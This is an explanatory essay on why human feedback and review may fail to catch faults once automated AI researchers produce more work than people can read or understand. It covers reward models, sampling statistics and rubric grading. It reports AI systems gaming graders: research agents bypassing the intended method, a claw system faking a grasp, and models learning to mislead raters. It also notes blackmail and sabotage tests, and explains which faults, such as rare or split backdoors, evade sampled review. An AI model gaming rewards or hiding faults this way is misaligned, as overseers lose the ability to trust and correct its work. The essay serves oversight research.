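# Why human feedback may fail when AI systems produce more research than people can inspect

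## How human feedback trains a model, and what automated AI research is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its work. People mark which outputs they think are good, and training then shifts the system towards outputs they would judge well. The method goes back to a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes RLHF as the most popular form of post-training, the stage that follows a language model's initial training on large amounts of text.

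RLHF depends on people being able to tell good work from bad. That is mostly a safe assumption for a recipe or a polite email. But AI companies now have their systems do research, especially on AI itself, and there the assumption may fail because of volume or comprehension. An AI system may produce more than people have time to read, such as a thousand routine experiments, even if a student could follow each one. It may also produce work that people cannot follow however long they look at it, such as a long argument in unfamiliar mathematics. Hiring more reviewers helps with the problem of volume but may do nothing for comprehension.

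### From outputs to a trained model

Training begins with a language model that can already write fluent text and code. Developers give the model a prompt and have it produce two or more outputs. A rater, meaning a person whose judgements are used in training, compares two of them and picks the better one. Raters do this for many pairs.

They cannot do it for every output, because training involves far more outputs than anyone could pay people to read. So developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It takes an output (together with its prompt) and returns a single number, the score r. One formula connects scores to choices:

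P(rater prefers a to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here a and b are two outputs for the same prompt, r(a) and r(b) are their scores, and P is the probability that the rater picks a. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, P is 0.5. If a scores one point higher than b, P is about 0.73, and if it scores three points higher, P is about 0.95. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians use to turn the results of paired contests into a ranking. The reward model's scores are meaningless at first, and developers adjust the model until the formula gives the highest probability it can to the choices that raters actually made.

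The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would leave the predictions unchanged. A score therefore shows how an output compares with others in the raters' predicted preferences, and has no absolute meaning such as "correct" or "safe". Whether the output is true affects its score only to the extent that it affected the raters' choices.

In the last step the language model itself changes. It produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The quantity that the algorithm tries to make as large as possible is:

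E[r(y)] − β · D(π ‖ π₀)

In this formula π is the model in training, or more exactly the probabilities with which it produces each possible output, and π₀ is the starting model. The letter y stands for an output of π, and E[r(y)] is the average score of such outputs over many prompts. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the logarithm of how many times more likely an output is under π than under π₀, averaged over the outputs of π, and it is zero when the two models behave identically. Developers choose the number β, which sets how heavily the formula penalizes moving away from π₀.

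The penalty is needed because the reward model learned from a limited range of outputs. Its scores for outputs far outside that range are little better than guesses, and without a penalty, training would push the model towards outputs with absurdly high scores. In the formula's exact solution, which practical training only approximates, each output's new probability is its old probability multiplied by e^(r(y)/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. A small β therefore turns slight differences in score into very large differences in behaviour.

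Companies also train models using automatic tests and the judgements of other AI models, but the dependence on people is clearest in RLHF.

### Correctness, the human verdict and the stand-in

The word "reward" can refer to three things here, and Wen and colleagues give each its own symbol. R* is true correctness, which is what the developers want. R^human is a person's verdict. R^train is the automatic stand-in for that verdict, usually a reward model, and it is the only one the training algorithm uses.

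Suppose an engineer asks a model for a program that decides whether a year is a leap year, and the model returns two. Program A is one line and answers yes whenever the year is divisible by 4. Program B is longer and a little awkward to read, but it applies the full rule, under which a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The engineer has a few minutes to compare them. Both programs answer correctly for 2023 and 2024, so the engineer picks A because it is shorter and clearer.

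A is incorrect because it makes 1900 a leap year, and B is correct. The calendar rules determine this, regardless of what the engineer thinks. Most real tasks have no such reference, so correctness is harder to establish. Wen and colleagues write that R* usually comes from expert evaluators working without a time limit, often by combining several experts' judgments, which is too expensive for large-scale training.

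A wins on the human verdict. The engineer's behaviour is normal, since people who check work under time pressure take shortcuts and miss subtle errors. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers because the answers were assertive, flattering or long.

The reward model is trained on many such verdicts. If other engineers choose as this one did, it learns to score programs like A above programs like B, say by one point. It then scores programs that no engineer will open. For example, it gives a high score to a short program that counts the days between two dates but handles only the ordinary cases. By the solution given above, if the starting model was equally likely to write A or B, the trained model writes A about 2.7 times as often as B when β is 1, and about 22,000 times as often when β is 0.1. The trained model almost always writes A in the second case,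 even though the engineers preferred A only 73% of the time and that preference was mistaken.

There are two gaps in this example, and they need different fixes. The stand-in may predict the engineers' verdict badly, and more ratings will usually improve it. But the engineers' verdict also differs from the correct one, and more ratings of the same quality won't close that gap, because even a perfect predictor of this engineer would still put A first. Closing it requires a better verdict, which could come from more time, a test on the year 1900, or someone who remembers the rule.

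Wen and colleagues measured both gaps on harder programs. They used algorithmic programming problems from the APPS collection, which had an average of 34 tests each, and counted a program as correct if it passed all of its tests. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. In a pilot, the students had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and had avoided awkward inputs such as very large numbers.

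The researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so they wrote a simple rule to stand in for one. A program got a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests and 0 if it did not. These rewards had a correlation of 0.59 with the students' verdicts, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. That is almost as high as the correlation between different students' verdicts (0.63), and higher than the correlation between the students' verdicts and whether the program was actually correct (0.49). The numbers come from a small group and a hand-made rule, so they may not hold for a company's paid raters and its large reward models. They do show that a stand-in can match human judgement closely and still be a poor guide to correctness.

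### What an automated researcher does

"AI R&D" is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides this work by the two main research jobs at AI companies. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas should get computing time. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor them for crashes, fix bugs and assemble datasets.

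An automated researcher is an AI system that carries out tasks of this sort with little human direction. In practice it is a language model set up as an agent that writes code, runs it, reads the result and chooses its next action, over and over, for hours. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes a study in which nine such agents proposed ideas, tested them and posted their findings to a shared forum. Such work produces both code, like the leap-year program, and conclusions, such as the claim that one training method beats another. To judge a conclusion, a rater needs to know how the agents ran the experiment as well as what they wrote about it.

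"Automation" has a loose meaning in this field. Toner and colleagues apply it to any use of AI that speeds up AI research, from code completion to a laboratory with no people. A figure for how automated a company is therefore means little without a definition of the term.

### How far the companies had got by late 2026

Code is the easiest part of AI research to count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. By September the share had passed 90 percent, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), an AI-generated Chinese news item about the company's amended share-offering document. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says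 this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. The Chinese item gives a figure of more than 45 times for the third quarter, which is so much higher that the two figures may not measure the same thing.

The best source for the number of agents is a set of indicators that Anthropic introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Using those figures, 杨 reported in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company at the same time in August 2026. Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development that month, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" here means that Claude did most of the work while a person gave high-level instructions and supervised. None of the work that Anthropic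 measured was fully autonomous.

Thirty thousand agents are not equivalent to thirty thousand researchers, because an agent may exist for only a few minutes to do one task for another agent. Hours of work give a different picture of scale. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by the middle of August, agents in the company's research organisation put in 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June.

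In the same post, published on September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first of two goals it set publicly in the autumn of 2025, which was to have an automated research intern by September 2026. The second is to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can do clearly specified pieces of research "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person several days. People still chose the priorities and decided which results to pursue. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

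Anthropic describes a similar division of labour. Its staff routinely give Claude code that trains a small model and ask it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster on average; a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic still sees large but narrowing gaps in its models' ability to choose what to work on. To test this, it collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and had its models suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how each session had ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice in 64 percent of cases, up from 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. The test was lenient because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

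METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also examined the pace, studying Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewing its employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's main estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers credited much of the change to help from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up other developers, so readers cannot retrace the reasoning in full.

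### Forecasts

Everything beyond this is prediction. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes OpenAI's planned system for March 2028, which would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI reports strong progress towards this system but says it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to AI that improves itself.

Estimates of the number of automated researchers need the same care. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) mentions public statements about hundreds of thousands working in parallel, but uses 10,000 in its own calculation. Lermen also writes that Anthropic has already run thousands of agents on alignment research, but Anthropic reports using nine in that study. If the 30,000 agents of August 2026 multiplied 3.3-fold each year, the growth rate Lermen uses for the world's AI computing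 capacity, they would pass one million in about three years. This calculation assumes steady growth and counts agents, many of which do far less than a researcher's job.

Specialists disagree about how far and how fast AI research will be automated. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60 percent, in a May 2026 statement that Lermen quotes. At the July 2025 workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, participants with strong views fell into two camps, one expecting rapid progress to a high degree of automation and the other expecting slower progress that levels off much earlier. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the disagreement soon, because the camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works and would interpret the same data differently.

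## The argument, premise by premise

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had spent a year at OpenAI working on ways to control very capable AI systems, set out the argument in *IIIc. Superalignment*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He imagines a superhuman AI system that writes a million lines of code in a programming language it has invented. A human rater is asked whether the code contains any security backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and can't tell. Without a verdict of safe or unsafe, training has nothing to reward or penalise, so he argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) "will predictably break down as AI systems get smarter".

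The reasoning comes from Aschenbrenner's former team at OpenAI. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which lists him as a contributor, announced the team and said it would have four years and a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured so far. The team's starting point was the claim that RLHF relies on people's ability to supervise AI, and that people will not reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. It planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability and run it at very large scale on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. The plan therefore also depended on someone checking an automated researcher's work.

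Five months later, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, including Aschenbrenner, used an early version of the example in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). Their million lines of code were "extremely complicated" but not written in a special language. People could not reliably judge whether the code did what the user wanted, whether the model answered questions about it honestly, or whether the code was safe to run.

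Aschenbrenner calls himself optimistic that the problem is solvable. He expects researchers to find a successor to RLHF, helped by AI assistants for raters and by the tendency of trained behaviour to carry over to new tasks. But he worries that if AI systems automate AI research, companies could go in less than a year from systems on which RLHF works well to systems on which it fails, with little time to find out what went wrong.

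### Four premises

Aschenbrenner tells a story about one rater and one program. Applied to research, the argument has four premises:

1. Feedback can reward or penalise only the differences that raters notice.
2. Noticing a fault in research takes a detailed understanding of the work.
3. Automated researchers will produce work that people do not understand in detail, because there is too much of it or because it is too hard.
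4. Faults that go unpenalised persist or grow.

If all four premises hold, then however long a company trains an automated researcher on human feedback, the results can still contain errors that the people checking them would probably not notice. The system need not intend any harm. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated safety research could produce convincing but disastrously wrong evidence even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

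The premise about noticing follows almost directly from the formula for raters' choices. Suppose two programs are identical except that one has a backdoor no rater can see. Raters will pick each about half the time, and the formula gives 0.5 only when the two scores are equal, so training does not favor the safe program. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an experiment in which people gave feedback to a system learning to grasp a ball with a claw. The system learned to place the claw between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball, and people rewarded it.

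The main objection is that training can also change behaviour that nobody rated. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes training a model on examples in which an assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. The model then behaved better in tests where it faced a dilemma itself and could blackmail someone or sabotage research. Training on close imitations of the tests had reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 22 percent to 3 percent, and the advice examples produced the same improvement with a twenty-eighth of the data. But people can recognise blackmail, so the developers knew what good behaviour looked like. They may not know this when the problem is a subtle flaw in an experiment.

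Reviewers may need to understand how a result was produced before they can judge it. Suppose agents report that training method A beats method B. The report is clear and the numbers are real, but the agents tried fifty settings for A and two for B. A reviewer will find the problem only by examining how the agents ran the comparison. However, people can often test a result without following how anyone reached it, for example by running a program on the year 1900 or repeating an experiment. How far that helps depends on the task. Bowkis and colleagues contrast crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts agree on what counts as success, with fuzzy ones, such as deciding what a paper's results imply. They call a fuzzy task hard to supervise when human judgement of it is systematically flawed, and they think AI safety research contains many such tasks.

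The claim that people will not understand the work is a prediction that had not clearly come true by the spring of 2026. In April Anthropic could still tell what its nine research agents had done and why, though it warned that later work might become an "alien science". Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team and now leads a similar one at Anthropic, said in January that the field was still working "on easy mode" because models were not really superhuman, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*. Both remarks predate the 30,000 agents of August. The best reply to the prediction is that other AI systems can help reviewers by explaining difficult work and pointing out its weak spots.

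The last premise contains two claims. The exact solution given earlier, in which training multiplies each output's probability by e^(r(y)/β), shows when each is true. Suppose 5 percent of a model's reports contain a hidden fault. If these reports get the same reward as the others, they still make up 5 percent after training. If the fault makes results look cleaner and raises the reward by 0.2, then with β at 0.1 their share rises to about 28 percent. Ngo and colleagues add that penalising the misbehaviour people catch can teach a model what they fail to notice. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says in Transformer that a model loses reward when it draws attention to problems in its own work.

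People can still discover unpenalised faults when later research builds on them and fails. Bowkis and colleagues accept that most sciences correct themselves this way. They doubt this will work when the faulty research is the evidence that a new AI system is safe, because the company may release the system before anyone finds the fault.

### Too much to read, or too hard to follow

The code in Aschenbrenner's example is hard to check for two separate reasons. It is a million lines long, and it is written in an invented language.

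A competent programmer can understand any given line in a million lines of code written in an ordinary language such as Python. With enough programmers, a company could have all of it read, and a sample would be enough if it only wanted to know how common bugs are. But dividing up the reading can miss a backdoor made of two harmless-looking pieces in different files, because a programmer who reads only one of the files won't see it. A large enough body of ordinary code can therefore contain faults that no single person is in a position to understand.

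An expert can read a one-page argument built on unfamiliar concepts in five minutes, reread it the next day, and still have no idea whether it is right. Adding a thousand equally puzzled experts would not help, and neither would sampling, since one reviewer can already read the whole argument. Aschenbrenner compares this to a model that invents quantum physics when its supervisors know only Newton's. More time may help if someone can teach the missing concepts. The problem then becomes more like one of volume, because the reviewer has a textbook to read as well as the page. Teaching might fail altogether where an argument relies on rules of thumb that an AI system has learned from patterns in vast amounts of data, a possibility that Bowkis and colleagues raise. Such rules may have no reasoning behind them to teach.

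Aschenbrenner makes much the same distinction, between "quantitatively" and "qualitatively" superhuman systems. He puts the million lines of code in the quantitative group, and expects AI assistants to help a lot with that group and less with the other. Putting the code there seems right even if it is written in the invented language, because a computer can run a program only if its language has exact rules, and people can learn those rules or have the program translated.

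Volume is also less of a threat to RLHF than the example suggests. A thousand routine experiments that are easy to follow pose no new problem for training, because raters can judge fifty and the reward model can score them all. Volume does harm training when a single output, such as a million-line program, is too big for one rater to judge. Work that nobody can follow also harms training, even if it is short.

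### Four jobs for human review

People review an automated researcher's output for four reasons, including training. Suppose a company's agents write 2,000 reports a month on ways to make AI models more honest. People rate some of the reports to train the agents, check a particular report before building on it, and check a random batch to estimate what share of all the reports is wrong. They also weigh the reports as a whole, along with other evidence, when deciding whether to release a new model. The argument gives reason to doubt human review in all four cases, but it needs the full set of premises only for training.

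| Job of review | Premises the argument needs | Can volume alone defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training signal | All four | Only if single outputs are too big to judge |
| Accepting a piece of work | Noticing faults takes understanding, and people lack it | Yes, if people must check every piece |
| Estimating an error rate | Noticing faults takes understanding, and people lack it | No, if people can judge a random sample |
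| Deciding to deploy | Noticing faults takes understanding, people lack it, and a wrong decision is hard to reverse | Yes, if nobody can weigh all the evidence |

Only the part of the argument about the training signal depends on how feedback changes a model. A reviewer who has to accept or reject one report faces the same difficulty whether its faults come from training, bad data or a human colleague. Figures for the whole batch help this reviewer little, because knowing that 95 percent of 2,000 reports are sound does not identify the 100 that are unsound.

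Having too many reports to inspect affects estimates of the error rate less than it affects reviewers' other tasks, but those estimates can be badly wrong without anyone noticing when faults are hard to detect. If 10 percent of the reports contain a serious fault and reviewers catch 40 percent of those faults, they will measure an error rate of 4 percent. Checking more reports will make them more confident in that figure without correcting it.

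The decision to deploy depends on what Bowkis and colleagues call an overall safety assessment, an estimate, drawn from many pieces of evidence, of how likely a new AI system is to be unsafe. By "unsafe" they mean that it pursues a hidden goal. If a company could release a system, notice the harm and withdraw it in time, a flawed assessment would be harmful but recoverable, so the argument needs the extra premise that the company could not do this. Aschenbrenner thinks that approving each new generation of superintelligence should eventually be as serious a decision as launching a military operation. He expects the evidence to be unclear. For example, a model might misbehave in a test, the company might adjust its training, and the automated researchers might then report good numbers that nobody quite understands.

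### Tests, rubrics and AI judges

The argument may seem out of date, because companies now do much of their training without human raters. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two other sources of reward. One is automatic checking, used mostly in mathematics and coding, where a computer can compare an answer with a known solution. The other is a rubric, a written list of criteria that an AI judge applies to each output.

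In a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain describe the tasks on which AI companies now train their models, drawing on information from 18 people at those companies and their suppliers. The grader is typically automatic, either a set of tests or a language model with a rubric. A task usually costs between $200 and $2,000 to make. They also cite a press report that in 2025 Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on such training material.

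Individual developers report the same shift. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese models, describes a sharp break with RLHF. DeepSeek uses fixed rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, it has dropped the usual reward model, which needs a great many human ratings. Instead, the language model itself judges outputs using rubrics, and training improves both its judging and its answers with only a minimal set of human annotations. By contrast, the vast majority of Anthropic's alignment training for its Claude 4 models was still RLHF on chat conversations. Anthropic has since added documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow and a wider range of training situations. OpenAI says it made GPT-6 Astra better aligned partly by improving its grading during reinforcement learning.

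So the hurried rater is no longer typical, and for some work this is clearly an improvement. A test on the year 1900 would catch the faulty leap-year program every time, with almost no effort. But someone has to think of testing 1900, because a test rewards or penalises only the differences it measures, and people usually decide what those are.

Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named reward hacking, scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture, as a top concern. A model might search for a published solution, or look at a later version of the code where the bug is already fixed. One interviewee said that making a grader robust takes "many many iterations". Another pointed out that many programs can pass the same tests, and the better-engineered ones earn no extra reward.

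Anthropic had this trouble with its nine agents researching better ways for a weak model to teach a strong one. A server automatically scored each method. On mathematics problems, one agent found that the most common answer was usually correct, so it skipped the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. When asked to predict whether code was correct, an agent ran the code against tests and read off the result. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries. It concluded that automated research needs evaluations the agents cannot tamper with, as well as people who inspect both results and methods.

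Rubrics reach further than tests, because they can cover qualities such as clarity or completeness. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the basic formula:

r(x, y) = w₁·s(c₁, x, y) + w₂·s(c₂, x, y) + … + w_K·s(c_K, x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the output, and c₁ to c_K are the K criteria in the rubric. The judge gives the output a score s on each criterion, and the weight w sets how much that criterion counts. A fault that affects none of these scores doesn't lower the model's overall score, even if it is serious and a person would have spotted it easily.

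*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives an example of what can follow. Rubric training raised a model's coverage of the relevant points in science questions from 51.8 to 62.9. An AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's in 262 of 300 comparisons. But within those 262 pairs, the trained model's answers passed a check for redundancy at most 1 percent of the time, compared with 35 to 42 percent for the untrained model's. A second AI judge did not rate the added completeness as worth the length. Padding is a minor and visible fault, but training on a research rubric that omits, say, fair comparisons between methods could make those comparisons worse, which would matter more.

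*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* reports that this kind of training is robust to erroneous rewards. That robustness should help most when a judge makes scattered mistakes. It helps less when every rubric omits the same fault, because the reward is then wrong in the same direction each time.

The AI judge also needs a source for its standards. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) describes training one model to write rubrics and another to apply them, so that the resulting scores rank answers in the order people preferred. This method still depends on human ratings, but indirectly. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the judge instead learns from several leading AI models, using the median of their scores on each criterion. The median removes the occasional mistake of a single model but keeps any mistake that most of them share.

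The new methods thus move much of the human judgement from the outputs to the measures. This considerably weakens the volume version of the argument, because a person can spend a week on one test, colleagues can criticise it, and the company can then apply it to a million programs. The comprehension version still holds, since people who do not understand a field will struggle to write a good rubric for it. They also have to write it before they see the outputs, so they must foresee faults that a rater would only have to recognise.

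It therefore matters how much of AI research has good measures, and so far the successes have come from research that has them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten kinds of misbehaviour that public benchmarks or automatic tools can detect, and it warns that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to start designing the measures themselves. A flaw in such a measure would affect all the later research that uses it.

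## How much people can read, and when a sample is enough

How far people fall behind automated researchers depends partly on how much text the agents write and how much a person can read in a day. Lermen estimated both in June 2026.

### Ten thousand agents and a thousand readers

Lermen assumes that 10,000 AI agents each write 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second around the clock, which comes to about 860 billion tokens a day. Lermen compares this with 1,000 researchers who spend a 40-hour week doing nothing but reading, at 250 words a minute. They would read 600 million words a week, an average of 86 million a day. The agents would therefore write about 10,000 tokens for every word the researchers could read. An English word averages about one and a third tokens, so this is about 7,500 words written for every word read.

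The figures for the agents are open to doubt. A thousand tokens a second looks like a peak rate. Lermen cites a 2025 post in which the chipmaker Nvidia announced that its hardware had passed that speed for a single user with the model Llama 4 Maverick. A record on one model is weak evidence about the everyday speed of the models that companies use for research. Agents also spend time waiting, such as while an experiment runs. Lermen replies that other agents would use the computing power in the meantime. That is reasonable, but then the 10,000 must count only the agents writing at any one moment, and the company needs enough computing power left over to run the agents' experiments.

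The largest uncertainty is which text people need to read. Much of what an agent writes is working notes, such as reasoning before an action, commands and false starts. A reviewer can usually skip these and read the report and the final code. But the notes sometimes matter. For example, only the record of the runs would show that agents had tried fifty settings for one training method and two for the method they compared it with.

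Suppose instead that the agents write 50 tokens a second, wait half the time, and people need to read only 1 percent of the text. Then 1,000 readers would have about 160 million words to read a day, less than twice what they can manage. Lermen's inputs and mine are both guesses, but replacing Lermen's with mine shrinks the gap from a factor of thousands to a factor of about two.

Other corrections widen the gap again. Anthropic's 30,000 agents are already three times Lermen's number, and few companies could spare 1,000 researchers to do nothing but read. A speed of 250 words a minute is for ordinary prose, and reviewers also have to check the work. If checking takes ten times as long as reading, 30,000 agents would produce nearly 60 times as much as 1,000 reviewers could check, even on the more modest assumptions.

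The gap will probably grow, whatever its size today, because people will not read much faster in 2030 than they do now. Lermen multiplies the agents' output by 3.3 each year, Epoch AI's estimate of the annual growth in the world's AI computing capacity since 2022. At that rate, after four years the agents would write about a million times as much as the 1,000 researchers could read.

Epoch AI has since published growth rates both below and above Lermen's. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5 times a year since 2024. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The 4.6 figure is the better guide here because it measures how much work agents can do. Over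 four years, that rate would multiply their output by about 450, compared with about 120 at Lermen's rate and 46 at the rate for raw capacity. However, one year of growth is weak evidence for a four-year projection.

Use inside one company can grow even faster. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson measures use by its value at the prices OpenAI charges customers. This growth rate cannot last long, since doubling every month for a year would be a 4,096-fold increase.

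A shortage of hardware is also unlikely to keep the number of agents near 10,000. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated from projected memory chip shipments that two years of AI hardware production could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents running today's most capable models. That total covers every kind of work worldwide, but even at the low end, one in a thousand would be tens of thousands of agents.

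Lermen concludes that people would need automated summaries that condense the agents' work about 10,000-fold. They would then depend on the AI system that wrote the summaries to include whatever mattered.

### What a sample can show

RLHF can still work despite this arithmetic, because it never required raters to read more than a small share of the outputs. A small share can be enough because the precision of a random sample depends almost entirely on the number of outputs people inspect rather than the total number.

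Suppose that 5 percent of a company's research reports contain a fault that reviewers always recognise. If they check a random sample of 1,000 reports, their estimate of that percentage will be within about 1.4 percentage points of the true figure 95 times out of 100. The margin is about the same whether the company has 100,000 reports or 100 million. For a fault this common, Lermen's ratio could rise from ten thousand to a million without making the estimate less accurate.

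Rare faults are different. The chance of finding at least one is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p·d)^n

Here p is the share of outputs that contain the fault, d is the probability that a reviewer looking at a faulty output notices the fault, and n is the number of outputs in the sample. For a fault in 1 of 100,000 outputs, p is 0.00001. If reviewers inspect 10,000 outputs perfectly, so that d is 1, they have about a 9.5 percent chance of finding at least one example. If they notice only half of the faults, so that d is 0.5, the chance is about 5 percent. The table gives results for other rates with the same sample size.

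| Share of outputs with the fault | Faulty outputs in a million | Chance of finding at least one if inspection is perfect | Chance if reviewers catch half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 99.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 63% | 39% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 1.0% | 0.5% |

The same formula shows how many faults could remain after a clean sample. If reviewers inspect 10,000 outputs perfectly and find nothing wrong, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^10,000, where p is the fault rate. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives about 3 in 10,000, or 300 faults in a million outputs. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which says that after n clean inspections, people can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3/n. If the reviewers catch only half the faults in the outputs they inspect, the limit rises to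 600 in a million.

A company could check more outputs. To have a 95 percent chance of finding a fault that affects 1 in 100,000 outputs, it would need to inspect about 300,000, even if reviewers never missed the fault when it was there. At an hour each, that would keep 1,000 full-time reviewers busy for seven and a half weeks. If the company had a million outputs, ten would have the fault, and the reviewers would find about three. They would know the problem existed but would still have to find the other seven.

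Reviewers may catch only half the faults for either of two reasons. Each reviewer may miss any given fault half the time through haste or bad luck, in which case a second independent reviewer would catch half of what the first missed. Or half the faults may be of a kind that no reviewer recognises. For those faults d is zero, so neither a second reviewer nor a sample of a billion will find them. The formula accounts for the volume of research but takes people's comprehension as given.

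Raters also have few chances to teach a model to avoid a rare fault. If they compare 50,000 pairs of outputs, a fault in 1 of every 100,000 outputs will come up about once, and a single comparison hardly changes the reward model, even if the rater gets it right. Still, if training makes a recognisable fault more common, people become more likely to find it, however many outputs the model produces. Once 1 output in 100 has the fault, a sample of 500 will contain about five examples.

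Reviewers are much more likely to find faults if they know which outputs to sample. Suppose a million outputs contain ten faults, all among the 20,000 outputs that control who may access a system. If reviewers check a random 10,000 of those 20,000, they have a 99.9 percent chance of finding at least one fault, compared with about 10 percent if they sample 10,000 from the whole million. But it is difficult to know in advance which outputs are dangerous.

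Sampling works worst on faults that involve more than one output. Suppose a backdoor is split between two files. If reviewers sample 1 percent of the files, they have a 1 in 100 chance of seeing each piece but only a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing both, and even then someone has to notice that the two belong together.

### Low stakes and high stakes

Three hundred faults in a million would be a very good record for routine experiments but a very bad one for decisions that could each cause a disaster. Paul Christiano distinguishes these situations in *Low stakes alignment* (2021). He defines a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

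In a low-stakes setting, developers do not have to foresee every difficult case. The system meets a new kind of problem and handles it badly for a while. People find examples in their samples and retrain it, and the damage stays small because each mistake was cheap. Christiano expresses this as a limit on how much worse the system does, in total, than one that wants what its developers want:

total loss ≤ constant × ρ · k · √T

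In this formula, ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause, k is the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the results, and T is the total number of decisions. If T grows 100-fold and nothing else changes, the limit on total loss grows tenfold, so the limit on the average loss per decision falls to a tenth. Mathematicians can prove such limits only for kinds of models simpler than neural networks. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks and says he would change his mind if experiments showed otherwise.

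Volume affects the limit on losses through k. If a company retrains its agents once a month while their output grows from 10,000 reports a month to a million, k and T both become 100 times larger. The limit on total loss becomes 1,000 times larger, and the limit on average loss per report ten times larger. These are only upper limits, so actual losses might be much lower. But a company that speeds up its agents without retraining them more often lets more mistakes accumulate before it can respond, and a setting that used to be low-stakes may no longer be.

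Christiano also requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt the training process or seize control of resources from people. This is unsafe to assume in AI research, because the agents write much of the code that trains their successors. If an agent introduces a bug into the program that calculates rewards, retraining will use the faulty rewards and may make things worse.

A random sample is enough when faults are common enough to appear in it, occur independently and can be fixed before they do much harm. Most bugs in routine experiments meet these conditions. A sample is not enough for faults that are rare and severe, or that do damage only in combination. The decision to release a new AI system may depend on a handful of results, and a serious error in one of them could lead to a bad decision even if the other million outputs were fine.

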